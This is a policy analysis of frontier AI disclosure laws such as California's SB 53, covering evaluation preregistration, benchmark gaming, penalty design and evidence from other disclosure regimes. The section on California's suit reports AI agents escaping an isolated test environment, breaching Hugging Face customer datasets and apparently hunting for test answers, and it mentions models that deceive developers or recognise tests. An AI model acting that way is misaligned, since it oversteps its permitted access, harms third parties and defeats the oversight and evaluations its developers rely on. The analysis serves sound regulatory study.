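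Registration takes more work but is practical even for models that don't exist yet. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers fixed their protocol on 25 March 2026, specified which future models would qualify, and then applied it to six models released later. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) goes further by covering whether evaluators published a dated plan before they built the test, including the criteria for leaving tasks out. *Reproducibility* (2025) cites research in which scientists found that registration could cause stress and lengthen projects, but still recommended it.

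Registration alone wouldn't stop a developer from registering 27 tests and publicising one. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. Requiring developers to publish every danger test result could discourage them from looking for bad ones, which is another reason to require a registered test for each danger. Developers could send the full log to the regulator and publish the number of runs and the range of scores.

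Developers can afford to meet a minimum standard for elicitation. The invented hacking test in the sample registry entry had 400 attempts of up to 20 million tokens each, or up to 8 billion tokens. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, the test would cost at most $40,000, which is little for a company that spends over $100 million on a training run. It is harder to decide how much effort is enough. The law could start by requiring developers to test with at least the best tools and highest reasoning setting they sell to customers.

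Random re-tests cost more, so a regulator would have to ration them. If a developer had manipulated five of its 50 reported results, re-testing ten at random would include at least one of the five about 69% of the time. But a lower score from an outside tester isn't proof of misconduct. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites research finding that outside tests often produce substantially lower scores than developers report, and that developers frequently use non-standard prompts. A regulator should therefore ask the developer about a gap before imposing a fine.

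Some gaming would get past all five rules. A developer could still choose an easy test, or train a model on problems that closely resemble a test's questions without using the questions themselves. *The Benchmark Trap* compares this kind of training to memorisation. A search for leaked questions wouldn't detect it, and fresh questions of the same kind wouldn't help much, although a different kind of test might.

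Repeating a test does not help if the model recognises it every time, because the second evaluator will get the same false reassurance as the first. These rules also cannot settle what a score means outside the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it unclear whether chemical and biological evaluations underestimate or overestimate risk, partly because they usually test one tool at a time, whereas a real project might combine several AI systems. This uncertainty means a developer can report every result accurately and still choose the interpretation that lets it release the model.

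## What penalties would make developers comply?

A developer that wants to leave a bad test result out of its report will weigh what it gains by hiding the result against what it could lose. The economist Gary Becker set out the logic in 1968, in his work on crime. A penalty deters a breach only if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the breach

Suppose reporting an evaluation result honestly would delay a new model by two weeks while engineers repaired its safeguards, and the company expects the model to add $200 million a month to its profits. Hiding the result is then worth about $100 million. If the company thinks it has a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed about $400 million to deter it.

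SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. If a violation has a one-in-four chance of being fined, that deters only violations worth less than $250,000 to the developer. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $128,000 a minute, so the maximum fine equals about eight minutes of its revenue.

A $1 million fine is still large enough to enforce some of SB 53's duties. A developer saves very little staff time by not listing the languages its model supports, and even a 10% chance of the full fine costs far more. The fine is too small when an honest disclosure would cost the developer a lot of money, such as when a model fails a safety test or its compute figure is just above a threshold.

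Companies also worry about losing customers and staff and, if they are listed, about lawsuits from shareholders. These losses could easily exceed $1 million, but they too depend on someone discovering the violation.

Doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the fine, so audits and re-tests can partly make up for a low maximum fine. But the chance of detection can't go above 100%, so a fine smaller than the developer's gain from a breach won't deter it. A large fine won't deter breaches either if nobody imposes it, as with the FDA's fines for missing trial results.

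### How do the designs compare?

An earlier draft of SB 53 included fines of up to $10 million. New York's legislature originally passed maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

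The table applies several penalty designs to the $100 million breach. These calculations are based on a breach that lasts 90 days and counts as one violation, and on assumed annual sales of $68 billion for the developer, which is four times Anthropic's third-quarter sales.

| Penalty | Most the developer could lose | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| California's maximum | $1 million | Even certainty is not enough |
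| New York's maximum, first violation | $1 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| EU maximum, 3% of turnover | $2.04 billion | About 5% |
| $10,000 a day | $900,000 | Even certainty is not enough |
| $5 million a day | $450 million | About 22% |
| Surrender of profits from the breach | $100 million | Certainty only breaks even |
| One-month hold on a model worth $200 million a month | $200 million | 50% |

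The EU's maximum fine is the only one in force for frontier AI that could deter a large breach. It rises with a company's sales, but it is based on the previous year's sales, so it would lag behind for a developer whose sales have just risen tenfold. For developers with little revenue, the maximum is €15 million. The Commission must consider the gravity and duration of a breach, so most fines would probably be well below the maximum. The Commission can also fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers to its requests for information.

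Daily fines work best for missing documents, because the developer can stop the fines at any time by filing. For a false document, the fines would have to run from the day the developer filed it, since otherwise they would start only when someone noticed it was false.

Taking away only the profits from a breach leaves a developer no worse off than if it had complied. If it has a 25% chance of getting caught, it keeps the whole gain three times out of four. American antitrust law lets victims recover three times their losses, and a penalty of three times the gain would deter developers whenever the chance of detection is above a third. Courts would still have to work out how much of a model's profit came from the breach, which is harder than applying a percentage to turnover.

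Shareholders bear the cost of a corporate fine, while the executive who approved the false report may already have collected a bonus for the launch. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an executive who wilfully certifies a false financial report faces up to $5 million in fines and 20 years in prison. SB 53 penalises only the company. Some states are trying to hold executives liable under older laws. The Florida Attorney General is asking a court to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for harm to Floridians. That suit, filed on 1 June, concerns the dangers of ChatGPT rather than a disclosure law, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

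Personal liability has a drawback too. A safety chief who could go to prison over an evaluation report may refuse to sign it until lawyers have removed the detail. Limiting liability to statements the signer knew were false would reduce this problem.

A delayed release may worry a developer more than a fine, because its rivals keep working in the meantime. The EU can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on one in an emergency. But officials will hesitate to withdraw a product that millions of people use at work, and developers know this. A threat to block a model's release until the developer files a missing report is more believable.

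### What has the Midas Project alleged?

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. Most public allegations of violations so far have come from the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies. The first concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating obliged OpenAI, under its own framework, to add safeguards against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not done so.

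OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

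The second allegation concerns the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May 2026. In it, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project found no tiers in any of the three system cards.

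OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. It describes the newer framework as an explanation of how its practices fit specific legal requirements. This defence might be adequate for cyber offence, where OpenAI put Astra in its highest risk class. It is weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess.

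The second allegation looks stronger because anyone can check whether a system card contains a tier, whereas the February dispute depends on what an ambiguous sentence meant. Neither appears to have led to a public case under SB 53.

### What counts as one violation?

SB 53 ties the penalty to the severity of the violation but doesn't specify how to count violations. If the Midas Project is right about the missing tiers, a court could find one continuing failure to follow the framework, three failures (one for each release) or 12 (four missing tiers in each of three releases). The maximum penalty would be $1 million, $3 million or $12 million respectively. Under New York's scale, which was not in force at the time, the same counts would give $1 million, $7 million and $34 million if the higher maximum for repeat violations applied to every violation after the first.

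The method of counting violations can matter more than the penalty for each one. California's Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but courts may count every misleading communication separately. In 2022, a state appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations.

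A disclosure law could avoid this uncertainty by counting each false or missing field for each model as one violation and adding a daily penalty until the developer corrects it. A false figure repeated on several web pages would count once. The total penalty would then depend on how much the developer hid, not on how many people read the report.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court. The case concerns an attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models took part over about two and a half days. The agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated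 testing environment. Hugging Face's investigation found that they had accessed five customer datasets and suggested that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

California appears to be suing over a frontier developer's safety statements without using SB 53, the law it wrote for that purpose. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only two old areas of law, unfair competition and public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with rights shared by a community, such as polluting a river. A summary of the claims in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (Vinyas, 2026), also lists none under SB 53.

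According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while deliberately removing safeguards from the models it was testing. The state also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

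The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. That gap is striking, but if most of the other 50 or so incidents were trivial, leaving them out may not have misled anyone.

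OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports his statement that OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The state's account of the subpoenas contradicts the claim of constructive engagement, which a judge could test by comparing the state's questions with OpenAI's answers. The state also contends that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). The court has not yet ruled on any of these claims.

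Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, repayment of money wrongly obtained, surrender of profits, and orders to stop the practices and fix the nuisance. If the court counted only the 80 incidents as violations, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it counted a million misled customers, the total could reach $5 billion.

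The state may have used the older laws because they offer a wider choice of remedies and don't require any link to catastrophic risk. But a court order could take years, and a reply to Vinyas's post suggests that the case will come too late to matter unless the state seeks a preliminary injunction. Vinyas notes that other states suing OpenAI have asked for more specific orders, including mandatory incident disclosure and a halt to developing new models until outsiders have verified the safeguards.

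### Why did SB 53's incident rule not cover the attack?

California officials said that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
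- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The attack was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but nobody died or was physically injured. It fell far below SB 53's catastrophe threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The fourth category comes closest. OpenAI's agents got past controls meant to isolate them, and the law's exception for tests designed to provoke deception might not apply, because OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. But breaking through a barrier isn't necessarily deceiving the developer. The state would also have to show that the attack revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That seems arguable when hundreds of agents break into another company without human direction, but under the law the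 developer makes the first judgement.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model acting autonomously without a user's request if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Under that wording, too, officials would have had to connect the Hugging Face attack to a larger danger. A simpler rule would require developers to report any unauthorised access by their models to someone else's computer system. That rule would have covered the attack without requiring anyone to estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

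### Who may sue?

Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. This prevents many weak cases, but it makes enforcement depend on one elected official's priorities and budget. Since the office won't confirm investigations, the Midas Project can't tell whether officials rejected its complaint or never read it.

Private groups are therefore trying other laws. In September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face attack. The suit relies partly on a state law, in force since January, that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

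In November, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under California's Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders rather than money. Private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties under that law, and must show that they lost money or property themselves. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation's staff time can count as such a loss.

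The Unfair Competition Law also lets plaintiffs sue over a practice that violates another statute. They might try to enforce SB 53 this way, though a developer would argue that the legislature reserved enforcement for the attorney general. A disclosure law could settle this question by letting private groups ask a court to make a developer submit a missing filing, while leaving fines to the state. That would probably be enough for a group that only wants the document published.

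### Should a prompt correction reduce the penalty?

A heavy fine gives a developer that has already made a mistake a reason to hide it. Suppose a developer discovers after a release that a software fault made its model look safer than it was. The penalty for a false report is $50 million, and the developer thinks it has a 20% chance of getting caught. Its expected loss is $10 million if it stays silent and $50 million if it confesses and pays in full.

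To change that, the law must reduce the penalty for a voluntary correction by more than 80%, to below $10 million. SB 53 excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it does not separately reduce penalties for developers that correct themselves.

Such a discount, often called a safe harbour, needs limits. Otherwise, the developer that gained $100 million by hiding a result for two weeks could correct its report on the fifteenth day and claim the discount. The discount should apply only to honest mistakes that the developer reports before a regulator, auditor or journalist asks. It also needs a deadline, perhaps ten days, that runs from when staff found the error. If it ran from when executives accepted that there was an error, they could extend the deadline by delaying that decision.

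### Would heavy fines make developers promise less?

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, complains that SB 53 sets a very low floor, because a company can adopt whatever safety plan it likes and then only has to follow it and be honest about it. Raising the fine for breaking the plan could therefore lead companies to write weaker plans. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 10% chance of breaking a particular promise, and a 30% chance of getting caught if it does. With a $1 million fine, making the promise has an expected cost of $30,000, which most developers would accept. With a $500 million fine, the expected cost is $15 million, and the company's lawyers would delete the promise or weaken it with a phrase like "where appropriate".

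This objection is right about promises developers make voluntarily, and it gets stronger as fines approach the level needed to deter serious breaches. Loose wording already helped OpenAI defend itself in February. If the company's framework had said plainly that the safeguards applied to every model with a high cyber risk, it would have had little room to argue.

The objection that large fines discourage disclosure is much weaker if the law lists what developers must report. A developer can't avoid a fine by leaving out its training compute if an omission carries the same fine as a false figure. Large fines should therefore apply mainly to required items, such as compute, the number of test runs and the score, with smaller fines for breaking commitments that go beyond the legal minimum. The law should also state that accurately reporting a bad result is not itself a violation, although the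 result could still prompt an investigation.

Incident reports are harder to protect from this effect, because a developer can't report what it hasn't noticed. If the deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, a heavy fine for missing it rewards companies that monitor their models poorly. OpenAI says it heard about the July attack from the victim. A law could start the deadline when a developer with reasonable monitoring would have noticed the incident, but regulators would then have to decide what reasonable monitoring is.

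## Does mandatory disclosure change behaviour?

Penalties can make a developer file an accurate report, but the report improves safety only if it changes what the developer does. Governments have required disclosure in many fields besides finance and clinical trials. In the best-studied cases, it seems to have protected miners, probably did little for restaurant customers and harmed some heart patients.

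### Mines, restaurants and hospitals

The most encouraging evidence comes from American mines. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed mine owners to include injuries and safety citations in their annual and quarterly reports, and to file a Form 8-K whenever they received an "imminent danger order". The same records were already on a government website. In *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) could therefore measure the effect of putting public information where investors would notice it. They compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners don't report to the SEC.

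Chicago Booth's summary, *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, reports that citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the comparison mines. Productivity fell by 0.9%. The median share price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse when a citation appeared in an 8-K as well as on the website. Three of the four researchers were based at the university that published the summary.

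Mines report their own injuries, so under-reporting could explain some of the fall, but citations, which government inspectors issue, also fell. A more serious problem is that an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people three months before the Act passed. A listed company owned the mine, and other listed companies may have feared bad publicity more than private ones did, even without the disclosure rule.

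Restaurant hygiene grades were once the standard example of successful disclosure. Los Angeles County had long inspected restaurants, but in January 1998, two months after a television report on filthy kitchens, it began issuing A, B or C grade cards for their windows. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched inspection results with sales tax records. They found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Hygiene scores had made no difference to revenue before the cards, but afterwards restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%.

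In some cities, restaurants could choose whether to display their grade cards, and hygiene improved almost as much there as where display was mandatory. This fits the unraveling argument, since diners who know that every restaurant has a grade can take a missing card as a sign of a poor one. But as Jin and Leslie acknowledge, owners may have expected display to become mandatory soon.

The finding that restaurant grading reduced illness did not hold up, though supporters often cited it and nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted grading. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected many more years of data and found that a huge salmonella outbreak, apparently caused mainly by one egg ranch, had hit southern California before grading began, and that cases were already falling when it did. In 1998,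 the salmonella rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. Applying the original method to southern counties that had not changed their rules produced the same "effect".

In a reply with the same main title, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Jin and Leslie (2019) argued that illness had still fallen relative to central and northern California. They suggested that the benefits of grading might have spread to the rest of southern California. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, responded that the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and that any benefit should have appeared in Los Angeles first. The outbreak is a much more plausible explanation.

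Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. But Jin and Leslie had relied on the fall in illness to show that kitchens had become cleaner, rather than inspectors more lenient. The Transparency Policy Project reports that the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% to 83% by 2003, but it is no longer clear how much of that rise reflects better hygiene.

Disclosure can also do harm. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery for individual hospitals and surgeons. They adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, but surgeons can notice risks that the adjustment misses. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 healthier patients, of whom 1% die, and 20 sicker ones, of whom 10% die. The overall death rate is 2.8%. If the surgeon turns away the sicker patients, the published rate falls to 1%. But if 15% of the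 patients turned away die without surgery, average deaths among all 100 patients rise from 2.8 to 3.8.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this pattern in records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994. They included everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, because surgeons' choice of patients couldn't affect who was in that group. Compared with other states, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became 4% to 5% less ill, as measured by their hospital use in the previous year, while heart attack patients as a whole did not.

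The sicker heart attack patients did worse. The share readmitted with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. One benefit of the report cards was that more of the severely ill patients went to teaching hospitals. Even so, Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Earlier studies that credited New York's report cards with dramatic improvements had counted only patients who had surgery.

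### Why does disclosure work in some cases and not others?

Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, studied eight American disclosure systems and concluded that a rule works when readers act differently because of what a company publishes, and the company notices and responds. The information must become what the paper calls "embedded" in the routine decisions of both sides. Readers will use it this way only if it helps them get something they want, is available when and where they make decisions, and is easy to understand.

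Diners often choose a restaurant online. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that posting San Francisco's hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to other restaurants. Labels on hazardous chemicals at work had little effect, partly because workers have few other job options.

Even when people respond to disclosure, the policy may fail. A shopper might use a nutrition label to choose biscuits with fewer calories but more saturated fat, which does nothing to prevent heart disease. When American factories had to report their toxic emissions, total releases fell, but some companies may have switched to chemicals that were more toxic but didn't have to be reported. An AI developer could similarly move its riskiest work to a kind of model the law doesn't cover.

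This account helps with designing a rule but is less useful for predicting whether the rule will work, because after a failure it is easy to conclude that the information was never embedded. Fung and colleagues also used the Los Angeles restaurant grades as a leading example of success, before the evidence for the grades' effects weakened.

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think mandatory disclosure usually fails. In their view, lawmakers adopt it because it is politically easy, companies have little incentive to do it well, and readers can't use what they receive. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010) adds that it often hurts the people it is supposed to help, and *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) says it "cannot be fixed".

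Much of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's case in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015) concerns ordinary people who lack the time and training to read fine print. That part of the argument is weaker for frontier AI filings, which would have a few expert readers. Their political argument applies more directly. A legislature can pass a disclosure law and claim to have dealt with a danger without reducing it. They want policymakers to ask which problems need meaningful regulation and what kind would help.

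Disclosure might also change behaviour when hardly anyone reads it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Hidden Work of Securities Disclosures* (2026) summarises interviews that Timothy Lytton and Anne Tucker conducted with 20 mutual fund professionals. The interviewees admitted that few small investors read a prospectus, but said that writing one gives a fund's lawyers the authority to stop a manager who strays from the published strategy, and that updating it every year forces departments to check that it is still true.

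A safety team at an AI company could use a published framework in the same way when managers want to skip a test. However, Lytton and Tucker chose people who produce or oversee disclosures for a living and have reason to think the work matters. They also think the effect depends on credible enforcement and the threat of lawsuits.

### Who would act on an AI filing?

Regulators have the clearest reason to read disclosures about catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Office can restrict a model, but California's officials can't stop a release, so the same alarming test result could have much more effect in Europe.

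Business customers can switch developers fairly easily, and they could add a question about test results to the forms they already use to vet suppliers. They would care most about reliability and their own legal exposure. Insurers could go further by charging a developer more, or refusing to cover it, if its tests were weak. This should work best for common losses such as data breaches, which past claims help insurers price, and would work badly for a catastrophe too large for them to cover.

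The mine study suggests that investors respond to safety information when it reaches them in a familiar form. Anthropic's flotation is less encouraging, because it raised a record sum despite the warnings in the prospectus. Buyers may already have known about the risk, or thought that most of the harm would fall on other people.

Staff may have more influence, because experienced AI researchers are hard to replace, understand the results and can refuse to work on a release. But a filing will affect them only if it contains something they didn't already know, such as a bad result from another team or evidence that a rival tests more thoroughly.

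### Would news of a rival's progress speed up the race?

Competitors would read the filings too. A developer that learned a rival was about to overtake it might cut its safety testing short, while one that learned it was well ahead might spend longer on it.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager model a race between states or companies in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Each competitor can improve its chances of winning by taking less care over safety, but a disaster would hurt all of them, whoever caused it. The model compares races in which competitors know everyone's capabilities, only their own, or not even their own.

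A much simpler example shows why information can make developers either more or less likely to rush. Suppose two developers are each equally likely to be strong or weak, and winning is worth $100 million to either. A developer that rushes beats an equally matched rival that doesn't, but a weak developer loses to a strong one even if it rushes. If the two are equally matched and make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning.

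Rushing raises a developer's chance of beating an equal rival by 50 percentage points, which is worth $50 million. Rushing is worth nothing against a stronger or weaker rival. A developer that knows only its own strength has a 50% chance of facing an equal rival, so rushing is worth $25 million to it on average.

| Expected cost of rushing to the developer | Each knows only its own strength | Both strengths are public |
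|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Both always rush | Both rush only when equal, in half of races |
| $40 million | Neither rushes | Both rush when equal, in half of races |

In the first case, disclosure halves the number of dangerous races. In the second, no race is dangerous without disclosure, but some become dangerous with it, because two developers that learn they are level have enough reason to rush.

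Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find the same two opposing effects. They conclude that public information can be safer than private information when a race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. In such a race, a known gap almost settles the result, so neither side gains much by taking risks. In a less decisive race, the competitor behind still has a fair chance, so learning about the gap does less to discourage it from taking risks. They also find that better safety technology may not reduce the overall danger, because competitors may respond by taking more risks. In an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, information made races more dangerous.

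These theoretical models describe a single contest, whereas AI developers release new models every few months and can copy each other's methods. The leading developers also seem fairly close to each other, and news of a rival's progress is most likely to do harm when a race is close. But developers can already test each other's released models, so publishing the compute used to train them would probably do little to change how developers see the race. Evaluation results for unreleased models could have a large effect, which is a good reason to file them confidentially.

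### First step, half-measure or burden?

Supporters of disclosure see it as a way to learn enough to write better rules. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the science of AI evaluation is still immature and recommend policies that generate evidence. Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step" that should not be the last. They think California still needs to strengthen outside evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Starting with disclosure is sensible if lawmakers later pass stronger rules, but no finding under SB 53 automatically leads to them.

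Critics who consider disclosure too weak want a duty of care, a power to stop releases, or both. A developer that reports that its model gives novices substantial help in making a pathogen, then releases the model anyway, may still comply with SB 53 if its framework allows the release. Under a duty of care, the developer could be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions, even if its report was honest. The vetoed SB 1047 included such a duty.

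Disclosure alone is a poor defence against irreversible harm. A duty of care has limits too, because it relies heavily on lawsuits, and compensation is little help if the damage exceeds what the developer can pay. A power to stop a release could prevent the harm, but officials using it on the basis of today's uncertain tests would sometimes block safe models. Both approaches depend on disclosure, because a judge needs the test results to decide whether a precaution was reasonable, and an official needs them to decide whether a release is too dangerous.

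The opposite complaint is that reporting burdens companies and favours the largest, which can spread the cost over more revenue. In finance, Brannon and Jennings (2020) attribute Uber's ten years as a highly valued private company partly to the cost of quarterly reporting. Governments pay as well. New York City increased its food safety budget by $3.2 million, or about 19%, to introduce restaurant grades.

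There are few solid estimates of compliance costs for frontier AI developers. As a rough illustration, a developer that needed ten extra staff at $300,000 each would spend $3 million a year. That is 0.6% of revenue for a company that has just passed California's $500 million threshold, and about 0.004% for one earning $68 billion. The burden is heavier for the smaller company, but it is unlikely to decide which of them survives. Independent audits and repeated tests would add to this cost.

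Delaying a release could cost developers far more than the paperwork would, but if the rule worked well, most of that cost would fall on those whose tests had found a problem.
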